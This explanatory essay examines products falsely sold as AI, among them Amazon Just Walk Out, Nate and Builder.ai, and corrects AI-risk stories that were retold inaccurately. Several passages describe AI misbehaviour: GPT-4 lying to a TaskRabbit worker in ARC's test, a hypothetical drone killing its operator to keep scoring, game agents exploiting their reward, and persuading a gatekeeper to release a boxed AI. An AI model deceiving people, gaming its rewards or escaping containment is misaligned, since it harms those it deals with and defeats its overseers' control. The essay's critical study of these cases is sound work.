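Researchers who deceive participants are expected to tell them the truth afterwards. Dahlbäck and colleagues explained to each participant what they had done and why, and offered to destroy the record of the conversation. They report laughter and no complaints, and suggest this may be because nobody had been embarrassed. Others had objected to the deception on ethical grounds.

Debriefing also produces evidence, because researchers learn in the interview whether participants believed they were using a machine. Debriefing then ends the false belief before anyone can act on it or pass it on. Companies that sold a human-run service as finished AI used the same technique but did not debrief people.

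### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, played the part of a superhuman AI, a machine that nobody knew how to build. Some people thought developers could safely contain such an AI by sealing it in a computer and letting it communicate only by text. Yudkowsky believed it would talk its keeper into releasing it. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) reports the results of two games he played against people who disagreed. His opponent, the "gatekeeper", could end the game at any time after two hours by still refusing to release him. Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper held out, but both gatekeepers let him out.

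The players published the outcomes but kept the conversations private. Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would tell themselves they would not have been convinced. He had a point, since people easily feel immune to an argument aimed at someone else. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking what happened. Ron Garret, a commenter on the web forum LessWrong, objected that the only evidence of a win was the gatekeeper's word, so the two players could have conspired.

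A conspiracy seems unlikely, because Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger stakes and said he had lost two of them, which a hoaxer would have little reason to invent. Outsiders can't tell why the gatekeepers gave in, which is a harder problem. The gatekeepers knew they were talking to a man, that no dangerous machine existed and that a wrong decision would cost them a few dollars. Someone guarding a real system would have far more reason to refuse, and perhaps more to gain by agreeing.

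If the reports are honest, two cases are enough to show that a person who is sure they can resist persuasion can be wrong. They can't show how often this happens, because there were few players and they chose to take part. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Hal Finney, who took part in the online discussion, also concluded that a superintelligence should be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thanked him and added that the second game had taken about four hours rather than two. Finney's inference is sensible if the AI would be better than people at persuasion, but the games provide no evidence for that premise because they measured one man's persuasiveness. Unlike Kelley, who could leave the room and see how his program performed without him, Yudkowsky had no program to test.

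## Products sold as automatic and run by people

A company whose software can't do a job yet can have people do it and let customers believe the software is working. Wizard-of-Oz studies use the same deception, but they tell participants afterwards. In July 2018 the Guardian called the practice "pseudo-AI". Its examples included Expensify, a company that processes business expenses, which had admitted in 2017 that people hired online were transcribing some of the receipts its software was supposed to read.

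A company can have decent reasons to start with people doing the work. The founders of the scheduling service Julie Desk learned what their software had to do by answering customers' emails themselves, and a start-up that fakes its product for a month may find out that nobody wants it before paying to build it. But customers, investors and reporters also treat a working product as evidence of what software can do, so it matters to them whether software or people did the work.

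### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Amazon opened its first checkout-free shop in Seattle in January 2018. Customers identified themselves at the entrance, took what they wanted and left. Cameras and sensors tracked what each person picked up, and Amazon charged the customer's account afterwards. The company later sold the system, Just Walk Out, to other retailers. In a September 2023 press release, an Amazon executive compared the technology to "magic".

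The Information had already reported on the people behind the system in May 2023, according to its later article *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024), but the news was limited to subscribers and hardly anyone noticed. According to that report, Amazon's team in India numbered over 1,000 in the middle of 2022, and its work included labelling video to train the system and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number but accepted that its staff did both things.

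In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing its Just Walk Out system from its large US grocery shops, and a year-old story about the system went viral. Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024) quotes the version that spread, from the website Gizmodo, in which correct bills depended on over 1,000 workers in India who watched and labelled video. Many readers came to believe that remote cashiers had been watching customers on camera as they shopped.

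People remember the figure of 700, but sources differ on what it counts. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which also draws on The Information's reporting, gives about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* (Del Rey, 2024) cites a version in which people were involved in 700 of every 1,000 shopping sessions. Theo Wayt, the reporter who broke the story, told the Seattle radio station KUOW that a review could concern an item that someone had picked up and put back (*Is Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' technology powered by AI*), so one shopping trip could produce several reviews. If trips that needed checking produced two reviews each on average, 700 reviews would cover 350 trips in 1,000. The figure therefore implies that people checked at most 70% of purchases, and the true share could have been much lower.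 Wayt concluded only that there were far more reviews than Amazon would have liked.

Amazon's replies changed over the following two weeks. It first said, in a reply quoted by Entrepreneur, that it was inaccurate to describe the system as relying on human reviewers and that the staff's main job was to label video. It then denied in a blog post that staff "watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". Jon Jenkins, the vice president in charge of the product, told Axios that staff watched some videos "after the fact", and that in a small percentage of cases a team of "way less than 1,000" people helped ensure that receipts were accurate.

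Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave the fullest answer in an interview with Del Rey for Fortune. The software assigns a confidence level to each event, such as a particular shopper taking a particular product. When the confidence falls below a threshold, a person may check the video before the customer gets the receipt. People also check a sample of other cases. When Del Rey asked about the 700, Kumar said it "sounds high". He said Amazon had labelled a significant portion of the early transactions in its large shops, but that this was done to train the software and not while it was generating receipts. He would not say what percentage of receipts people reviewed.

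These denials are mainly about whether people watched shoppers live, but the important question, as with Julie Desk's emails, is whether a person corrected the bill before it was sent. According to KUOW, receipts often arrived hours after the customer had left because a reviewer was going through the footage. Amazon's staff checked some receipts at that stage and labelled other footage only for training, and the figure of 700 may well combine the two, as Kumar guessed. To separate them, an outsider would need to know what share of receipts people checked before sending and what share they changed.

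In 2022, software probably produced most of the bills and people checked many of them. The share they checked had probably fallen by the time the story spread. Kumar told GeekWire that human involvement had been declining, and that the company could not have opened so many shops at once otherwise. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the system did keep spreading. According to Amazon, it was running in just over 140 shops owned by other companies in April 2024 and in more than 360 third-party locations by January 2026, when Amazon announced that it was closing its own Go and Fresh shops. This growth is only weak evidence about the software, since a company can also open more shops by hiring more reviewers.

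Readers ignored the report while they were excited about AI, and a year later they took the same facts as proof that the AI had been a sham. Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) drew a general lesson about AI in its headline. But Amazon had more ordinary reasons for the withdrawal. Cameras and sensors cost more in larger shops, and people doing a big weekly shop like to see a running total, which Just Walk Out could not show them.

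### Nate and the staged purchase

Nate was a New York start-up with a shopping app. A customer who found shoes on any retailer's website could tap "buy" in the app, and Nate would choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the order. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did all this. One set of slides described the product as "the first non-human executive assistant that can buy anything, anywhere".

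On April 9, 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, sued him over the same conduct. He has pleaded not guilty. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" while Nate was claiming to use AI, and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

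The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) says Nate raised over $42 million: $4 million from each of two investors in the spring of 2020, and about $34 million in a second round by June 2021. That June, Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares, and a Nate employee told him in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

In February 2020 an employee of one investor asked for Nate's current failure rate, "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger answered that success ranged from 93% to 97%, leaving aside problems such as declined cards and assuming a user base that represented the entire world. For the shops that Nate's customers used most, he put it above 99%. With those conditions, the figure did not describe any actual set of orders. It would have been harder for Saniger to answer this way if the employee had asked how many orders Nate received the previous week and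 how many went through without anyone touching them.

The same investor also tried the app, and the purchase seemed to work. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to complete the test orders, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that staff would promptly handle anything those people bought later. A successful purchase was therefore weak evidence that the app was automated.

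Better tests of Nate's automation were available. An order from an address that Nate did not recognise would at least have received ordinary treatment. Saniger had told another investor that an order took ten seconds on average, while the SEC says that a person needed substantially longer, so comparing the time of the tap with the time on the retailer's confirmation might have revealed the delay. Several hundred orders placed in the same minute would have strained a call centre far more than a program. The most direct evidence was an internal dashboard that displayed the automation rate, but prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to it and told people that the data were a trade secret.

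The SEC alleges that he also instructed the automation engineers not to tell other employees how the AI was progressing. A Nate salesperson might therefore have given an investor a sincere, confident and false account of the product. Testimony from insiders is useful evidence only if they could see the part of the system in question.

In the autumn of 2021 the app began to complete a significant portion of its orders without manual work. It used bots, which are scripts written for particular websites. Saniger had earlier dismissed bots in his own slides because they "crash every time the merchant adds a new product". According to the SEC, the promised AI still did not complete these orders.

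An article in The Information cast doubt on Nate's AI in June 2022. The government alleges that Saniger responded by saying Nate relied on people only for a few purposes, such as handling payment risk, labelling data and completing purchases in "edge cases", according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a briefing on the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Nate failed to raise more money and shut down in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all the money they had put in.

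The case has moved slowly because Saniger lives in Spain. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was released on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). As of June 2026, the criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for November 5. Quinn Emanuel calls it the first case about false AI claims to head towards a trial instead of a settlement, so no jury has yet considered this kind of evidence.

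Matthew Podolsky, the acting US attorney, said when announcing the charges that such deception also "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs". That seems plausible but would be hard to measure. When the next company collapsed, the public was ready to believe the worst about it.

### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai sold custom apps and websites under the brand of an AI assistant called Natasha. Microsoft was among its backers, and investors valued it at $1.5 billion in 2023. It went bankrupt in the late spring of 2025, and news sites around the world reported that its AI had really been 700 engineers in India.

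Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, repeated this claim. A week later, after talking to several people who had worked at the company, he retracted it in *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*. The Financial Times had traced the story to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record of reporting. A finance writer then shared it with more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn, and publications quoted it from there.

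According to the former staff, about 15 engineers built a real code generator, Natasha CodeGen, which used the commercial language models GPT and Claude. The company announced it in December 2023. The program took a description of a feature, planned the work, wrote tests, generated code and submitted the code only if it passed the tests. Each task took a few minutes. The engineers also kept a set of coding problems for comparing new models.

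Builder.ai did employ about 300 programmers of its own, who spent much of their time building in-house versions of products such as Zoom and Slack. Outsourcing firms supplied another 500 to 1,000, in India and in other countries including Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine and Poland, who built apps for customers. Orosz thinks these outsourced programmers are the likely source of the figure of 700. The company did not hide them completely. In 2021, Natasha's pitch to customers was that "me and my network of geeks build it".

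Orosz also argues that by 2024, using 700 people to imitate a code generator would have been slower and more expensive than running a real one. A person needs perhaps 10 to 30 minutes to write code that a customer expects from a chatbot almost at once. If a company paid its programmers a bonus for answering within three minutes, they would use a language model to do it, and the company might as well have connected the customer to the model directly.

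This is convincing about the code generator in 2024, but it doesn't cover earlier years, when no such models were on sale. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the same business, then called Engineer.ai, relied mostly on human engineers for app-building work that it attributed to AI. The viral version in 2025 also had some apparent support. TechSpot, citing documents and employee accounts that Bloomberg had reviewed, reported that engineers were instructed to mimic AI-generated responses, and quoted an unnamed engineer from Bangalore who was told "to never mention our location or use Indian English phrases". A company might give that last instruction to staff who are posing as software, but it might also give it to staff who deal with British clients under their own job titles, if it would rather not advertise that they work offshore.

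Orosz's sources also have a personal stake, because they are looking for jobs and don't want employers to think they spent years impersonating a chatbot. But they described a specific system, which the company had shown running in videos a year before the collapse. The claim that 700 people posed as an AI is probably false, though Builder.ai's marketing probably did give software too much credit for apps that people largely wrote.

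The false story also drew attention away from why the company failed. The Financial Times reported that Builder.ai had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million, and that its 2023 sales figure would fall from $180 million to roughly $45 million. Lenders seized its remaining cash. Investors had good reason to feel misled by the company's accounts. Dexerto's *Builder.io in PR nightmare after AI rival exposed* describes how an unrelated company, Builder.io, had to explain that it was a different business.

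The makers of the January 2024 George Carlin special, which was presented as AI-generated, did not admit that a person had written it until they faced a legal threat. Human authorship is more believable, since the script was an hour long and coherent and the language models of the time wrote poor stand-up. But the admission still needs checking, because it was convenient for people facing a complaint that they had fed Carlin's recordings to a machine. Dated drafts would have been better evidence than the makers' word. Viewers who argued about whether a program could replace Carlin were probably judging jokes written by a person.

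### Robots and cars with distant staff

Tesla showed its humanoid robot, Optimus, at an event near Los Angeles on October 10, 2024. Several of the robots walked among the guests, poured drinks, played games and chatted. Many people who saw the videos took them for a demonstration of what Tesla's AI could do. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Tesla staff had controlled some of the robots' abilities remotely. During the event, a voice from one robot had told a guest that a human was assisting.

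People probably did not control everything the robots did. Robert Scoble, a technology writer who was there, said an engineer had told him that AI ran the walking. Balance suits a program because it needs corrections many times a second, while banter with strangers in a noisy crowd suits a person. Tesla could have put a sign on each robot listing what AI controlled and what people controlled. Without one, viewers credited the machine with the conversation, which was the most impressive part and the one people were most likely doing.

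1X, a robotics company, was more open. In October 2025 it began taking orders for a household robot called NEO at $20,000. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent time with one, and an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told her that early buyers would have to let operators control the robot in their homes, at times the buyers agreed to, so that it could learn from those sessions. Buyers who read the terms will know this, but someone who sees an uncaptioned ten-second clip of NEO loading a dishwasher may well think the robot is acting on its own.

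In all of these demonstrations a person was driving the machine from a distance, which is called remote operation. In remote assistance, a person gives advice but the machine controls its own movement. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, uses remote assistance. When a car's software can't confidently interpret something, such as traffic cones that may or may not close a lane, the car can send a question and its camera views to a member of staff, who answers the question or suggests a path. The software takes the answer into account along with everything else it detects, and it does the steering and braking.

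Delay is one practical reason for remote staff to advise a car rather than drive it. A car moving at 30 miles an hour covers 44 feet in a second. If pictures take an eighth of a second to reach a distant driver and commands take as long to come back, the car travels 11 feet before it can respond to anything the driver saw. A person who only has to say whether a lane is closed can take several seconds to answer while the car waits. A dropped connection also leaves a remotely driven machine without a driver, whereas an advised car can carry on until it meets something it can't resolve, and then has to stop or find another way.

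Many people first heard about Waymo's remote assistants in February 2026, when its chief safety officer told a US Senate hearing that some of them work in the Philippines. People soon claimed online that Filipino workers were driving the taxis. Later that month, Waymo wrote to Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any one time, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars.

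That is one assistant for every 43 cars. Even if only a third of the fleet were on the road, each assistant would have about 14 cars, and nobody can drive 14 cars at once. The number comes from Waymo and could be wrong, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten before remote driving could explain most of the trips. Waymo's cars do drive themselves nearly all the time, and the people who concluded otherwise wrongly assumed there was a hidden driver.

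A head count can't show how often the cars request help, or how many would be stranded without it. The share of time that cars receive help is a more useful figure. In 2023, the chief executive of Cruise, a competitor that General Motors has since shut down, said that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Even a small percentage can include the most difficult moments. If a remote assistant wrongly tells a car that a lane is open and the car enters it, the statement "the car was driving itself" is true but omits the cause. An investigator would need to see the question the car sent, the answer it received, and what its software did with that answer.

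### How common the practice is

The most quoted statistic comes from MMC Ventures, a London investment firm. In 2019 it examined 2,830 European start-ups listed as AI companies, and in about 40% of them it found no evidence that AI was material to the product. Headlines presented this as 40% of AI start-ups not using AI.

MMC's figure is nearly useless as an estimate of pseudo-AI. Other websites had often applied the AI label, so some of these companies may never have claimed it. Most were presumably selling ordinary software without hidden workers. The survey would also have missed companies that have some real AI but use people to do what it can't, as Amazon's critics alleged. MMC did find a motive for pseudo-AI, since start-ups with the AI label raised between 15% and 50% more money than other software companies. In the KUOW report, Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist who studies start-ups,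 pointed out another motive, which is that it is easier to pay workers very little if nobody knows they exist.

Court cases don't give a rate either. In most of the enforcement actions that Quinn Emanuel lists, the company claimed an ability that neither software nor people provided. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 in 2024 over claims to AI-driven services that the SEC said they did not have. The head of an advertising company, Kubient, went to prison for a year and a day after reporting results from data that its fraud-detection software had never analysed.

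Both the Nate case and the SEC's settlement with Presto Automation, which Holland & Knight (2025) discuss together, involved hidden workers. Presto sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, and the SEC found that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. Two cases in several years is very few, but regulators mostly learn of a deception after a company runs out of money or a reporter finds an employee willing to talk. A company that hides its workers well and then replaces them with software that works may never be counted.

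The answer must also have changed since 2019. Hiding a person behind a product makes commercial sense only while the person does the job better or more cheaply than a program. That stopped being true some time ago for reading receipts, scheduling meetings and writing code, and a chatbot that writes a working program in 20 seconds almost certainly has no person behind it. People still did housework better or more cheaply than a program when 1X began selling its robot.

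## Tests and thought experiments retold as AI acting alone

Nate hid its workers on purpose, but three well-known stories about dangerous AI misled people by accident. In the first, a summary left out what the researchers had done. In the second, a speaker described an imagined event as if it had happened. In the third, a security company found a file without knowing who had written it.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

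Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, test whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire money. ARC found the model ineffective at the task. OpenAI described the results in a system card, a document on the model's risks included in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card also gave an example, in five short steps, that became much better known than ARC's finding.

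The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

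The Telegraph's *ChatGPT posed as blind person to pass online anti-bot test* (2023) reported that the program had "tricked an unwitting human". Vice wrote that GPT-4 had deceived a person "in order to get what it wanted done", but acknowledged that some details of the experiment were unclear. The Spectator Australia wrote that the chatbot used TaskRabbit "on its own", but added that the chatbot was following an earlier instruction.

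The transcript in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* shows that hiring a person was the researchers' idea. In the prompt, they told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service, and that its task was to hire a human to open the account. The worker did so without asking any awkward questions, which completed the original task, as the blog post *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* points out.

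The famous part began when the model tried to log in to check the account and encountered another CAPTCHA. It planned to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher replaced that plan with a note that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs but its TaskRabbit worker could.

| Step | What the model did | What the researchers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
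| Hiring someone | Wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker | Told it to hire a human, and supplied an account, a false name and a debit card with $250 |
| Using the websites | Issued commands such as "click on Send" | Carried out each command and typed back what the page showed |
| Getting past the login puzzle | Asked the worker for help and offered to send a screenshot | Replaced its plan with the hint about the worker |
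| Answering the robot question | Decided to hide what it was and invented the vision impairment | Passed the message on |
| Finishing | Gave the worker five stars and a 10% tip, then returned to the login page | Ended the run when the puzzle turned out to have expired |

The system card omitted that last row. The lie persuaded the worker to give an answer, but the model never logged in, plausibly because relaying everything through a person had taken too long.

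ARC explained that it helped the model past seemingly trivial obstacles because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond those of current models. In later tests, ARC stopped helping agents that got stuck. The blog post argues that a fair researcher would have ended the run after the model's mistake and started another. That seems too strict for a test of what a model might nearly be able to do. But the card did not mention the help, and readers needed to know about it to judge how much the model had done alone.

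GPT-4 did write the lie itself. Nobody suggested it, and the model could have told the truth or ignored the question. But the researchers had made a lie more likely. They had given the model the "fake name" Mary Brown, and the worker was already calling it Mary, so an honest answer would have exposed the cover they had set up. The excuse was also close to what the model had read in its prompt, that it could not process images.

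The story is therefore fair evidence that GPT-4 could invent a usable lie during a task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, defends it on roughly these grounds, describing the researchers' help but adding that the lie was still the model's choice. It also concludes that GPT-4 was "fully capable of getting humans to do things for it", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one paid worker who had already solved a puzzle before asking the question. The run also can't show how often GPT-4 would lie, because a footnote in the system card describes its examples as "cherry picked".

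### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's write-up, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, covered the talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. According to the write-up, Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Because the operator sometimes refused permission, the drone killed the operator. When the trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

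Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), a post on an aviation blog, collected the headlines, including "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test".

On June 2 the society added a correction, quoted by PolitiFact, in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force told Navy Times (2023) that it had run no such simulation and that Hamilton's comments had probably been "taken out of context". The claim about context is unconvincing, because the society had quoted him saying "We were training it in simulation" and "It killed the operator", and in context those sentences describe something that happened. Reporters were still wrong to treat his anecdote as a test result when it came without a date, a system's name or any data.

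An air force embarrassed by a real test might have issued the same denial. This one is believable partly because Hamilton withdrew the claim, and partly because the story requires an odd simulation design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone finds ten missile sites, the operator forbids three of the strikes, and each site destroyed earns a point. An obedient drone scores seven. If strikes go ahead unless the operator forbids them, a drone that kills the operator first scores ten. If every strike needs the operator's approval, killing the operator leaves the drone with zero. If the drone can ignore the operator and still score, it has no reason to attack anyone. The story therefore works only if strikes go ahead unless the operator forbids them. Someone would also have had to program the simulation so that a missile could destroy the operator and the tower.

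In the same correction, Hamilton said in his defence that the Air Force had never run such a test and did not need one to see that the result was plausible. There is good evidence for the general point. Dharna and colleagues include the researcher Jakob Foerster's account of training agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents' scores rose as expected, but when the team watched them play, it found that they had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their own troops. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well on their behalf, so the agents earned points outside the setup in which the researchers wanted to train them.

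Another case in the same collection shows why running the experiment would still matter. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs, but this exploited errors in the imitation and would have failed in the real game. A drone that killed its operator in a simulation might likewise have found a flaw in the simulator. Hamilton's story clearly illustrates how a badly chosen score can reward the wrong act, but it is not evidence of how often training would produce that act or whether ordinary safeguards would prevent it.

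### PromptLock

On August 27, 2025, the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malicious software that steals or encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. It normally carries its attack code, but PromptLock carried instructions in plain English and passed them to a freely available language model, which wrote the code while PromptLock was running. The code could therefore vary between computers, which would make it harder for antivirus software to recognise.

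ESET found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The uploader may have been a victim, a criminal checking whether scanners would catch the file, or a researcher trying something out. ESET said in its announcement that it considered PromptLock a proof of concept, a program written to show that something can be done. On the same day, Witts (2025) wrote in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* that it had been found "in the wild", a phrase security specialists use for malware circulating outside a laboratory.

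The doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues built PromptLock as a research prototype called Ransomware 3.0, according to *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, a statement from NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school. The team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking where it came from, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

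Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* describes simulations in which the university's prototype mapped a victim's computers, picked out valuable files, stole or encrypted them and wrote the ransom note. It worked on personal computers, company servers and industrial control systems. The university said the program did not function outside the lab. ESET's announcement also said that PromptLock "autonomously determines" whether to steal or encrypt data, but the same sentence mentions "predefined text prompts", so the model was choosing within a plan that people had written.

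In an update on September 3, ESET maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. This is a fair description of the design, but it was wrong to infer that criminals had made the program and were using it. ESET had not claimed this, although its announcement made the mistake easy by calling the threat "very real".

SecurityWeek defended the wider warning, writing that AI-powered ransomware "is here", although PromptLock was not an example of it. Infosecurity Magazine mentions a criminal who had used Anthropic's model Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware. That crime was real and arguably more worrying than a prototype, but the criminal used AI as a programming assistant before any attack, whereas PromptLock called a model while it was running. The NYU team showed in a lab that ransomware could work this way, but the criminal's use of Claude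 is not evidence that anyone had tried it on a victim.

### How the corrections spread

The corrections concern events of 2023 and 2025 and are not evidence about what agents can do in late 2026. GPT-4 needed a researcher to click on links for it, but current agents can browse websites themselves, and there are confirmed cases from 2026 of agents acting unaided.

The drone correction seems to have spread best. It was short, it reversed the original headline, and it came from the speaker, the conference organiser and the Air Force within days of the story going viral. Several outlets gave it its own headline, including Jalopnik, which had run the original story and followed it with *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*.

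The first version of the story kept circulating after Vice changed its article. Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) checked an Instagram post that showed the unchanged article. In June 2026, Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* still described a drone that "decided it would be more efficient to remove its human operator", and called this a test.

The Hacker News (2025) and Infosecurity Magazine corrected their PromptLock stories by adding updates to the original articles, which earlier readers would have seen only if they came back. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), a September 2 entry in the OECD's intergovernmental monitor of AI incidents, already noted that nobody had deployed the program maliciously. A month later, *When AI Turns Against Us* (2025), a blog post from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF,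 still gave PromptLock as an example of AI "being weaponized".

Some of the PromptLock corrections introduced a new error. iTnews wrote that ESET had judged the files to be functional ransomware made by malicious actors, and Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* said ESET had announced finding the program in the wild. ESET's announcement had already called the program a proof of concept, but readers of these articles would conclude that ESET had been badly fooled.

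The TaskRabbit story was the hardest to correct because every step in the system card had happened, so there was nothing to retract. The missing facts were about who had done what, which takes several paragraphs to explain and makes a weak headline. ARC's testers, who now work as a separate organisation called METR, posted more information on March 17, 2023, within days of the first news stories, as *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023) records. The six-page transcript reached far fewer people than the system card's five steps had.

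The AI Incident Database's *GPT-4 Reportedly Posed as Blind Person to Convince Human to Complete CAPTCHA* shows how long the gap between a test and its retelling can last. In November 2025 the database filed the event under AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and dated it to after the model's release, although the test came before. By August 2026 the entry gave the right timing and a milder category, fraud and manipulation, but still listed AI as the main cause and the act as intentional. It did not mention the researchers' help, and the only two reports attached to it were the Telegraph's article and OpenAI's technical report. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database will count this one as the model's own doing.

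Knowing about the help does not always change the conclusion people draw. *The Start Button Problem* (2025), a paper on human responsibility for AI, reports the researcher's hint but still treats the experiment as a demonstration of the model's "generality and agency". Its claim that GPT-4 devised the excuse is better supported. Crooked Timber's *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* (2023) discusses a video in which Eliezer Yudkowsky used the story. The blog's account accurately states that GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired to trick the worker, but leaves out who thought of asking the worker.

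Examples like these show that uncorrected versions last for years, but not how many people believe them, since an old page may have almost no readers. The position of a correction probably makes some difference. A copy of the Royal Aeronautical Society's article saved in a reading app has Hamilton's original words and no correction. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the same passage on June 1, 2023, and later added a note directly beneath it saying that the story had turned out to be a thought experiment, so anyone who copies the quotation from Willison (2023) will find the correction too.

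## Moltbook, the social network for AI agents

The TaskRabbit transcript showed who had done what in a single test, but outsiders had no such transcript for any of the hundreds of thousands of posts on Moltbook. Matt Schlicht opened the site on January 28, 2026. It looks like the discussion forum Reddit, but its rules let only AI agents post, comment and vote, while people watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents (MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer, used it too). An owner describes an OpenClaw agent's character in a file called SOUL.md. Moltbook supplied a second file, SKILL.md, with instructions for using the site and suggestions for what to post about.

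*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours and that by January 31 the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. Agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism based on lobsters and moulting, declared humanity obsolete in manifestos, and seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning the point at which AI advances beyond human control. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. A cryptocurrency named after the site rose by more than 1,800% in a day.

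Some of the evidence quickly proved unreliable. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots. He found that some came from people's marketing accounts and others showed posts that had never existed on the site.

### What the open database revealed

Schlicht had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for Moltbook and had left the programming to AI. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a security flaw that resulted. Within minutes of browsing the site, Wiz's researchers found a key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. The key let them read and change the whole database, including login tokens for 1.5 million agents.

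The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit how fast a person could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. People could also publish "agent" posts without any AI by sending the site a simple web request. Anyone who copied a token from the database could post as that agent, including the most famous ones. The researchers also rewrote an existing post to prove that they could. Moltbook closed the last of these database holes at about 01:00 UTC on February 1, so they were open when the best-known posts appeared. Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had made a given post.

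Wiz's conclusion that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" fairly describes who registered the accounts, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts. Every agent on Moltbook is supposed to have an owner, so finding the owners proves nothing about authorship. Someone with 88 agents is also unlikely to be typing for all of them. Most of the 1.5 million accounts seem to have done nothing, since Li counted 55,932 authors in the first two weeks, under 4% of the total. The open database made the headline number of agents meaningless and meant that a person could have written any particular post, but it didn't show how often people did.

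### Li's timing method

Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to answer that question by looking at when posts were made. The first version of Li's paper used 91,792 posts, and the second extended the data to February 10, for a total of 226,938 posts.

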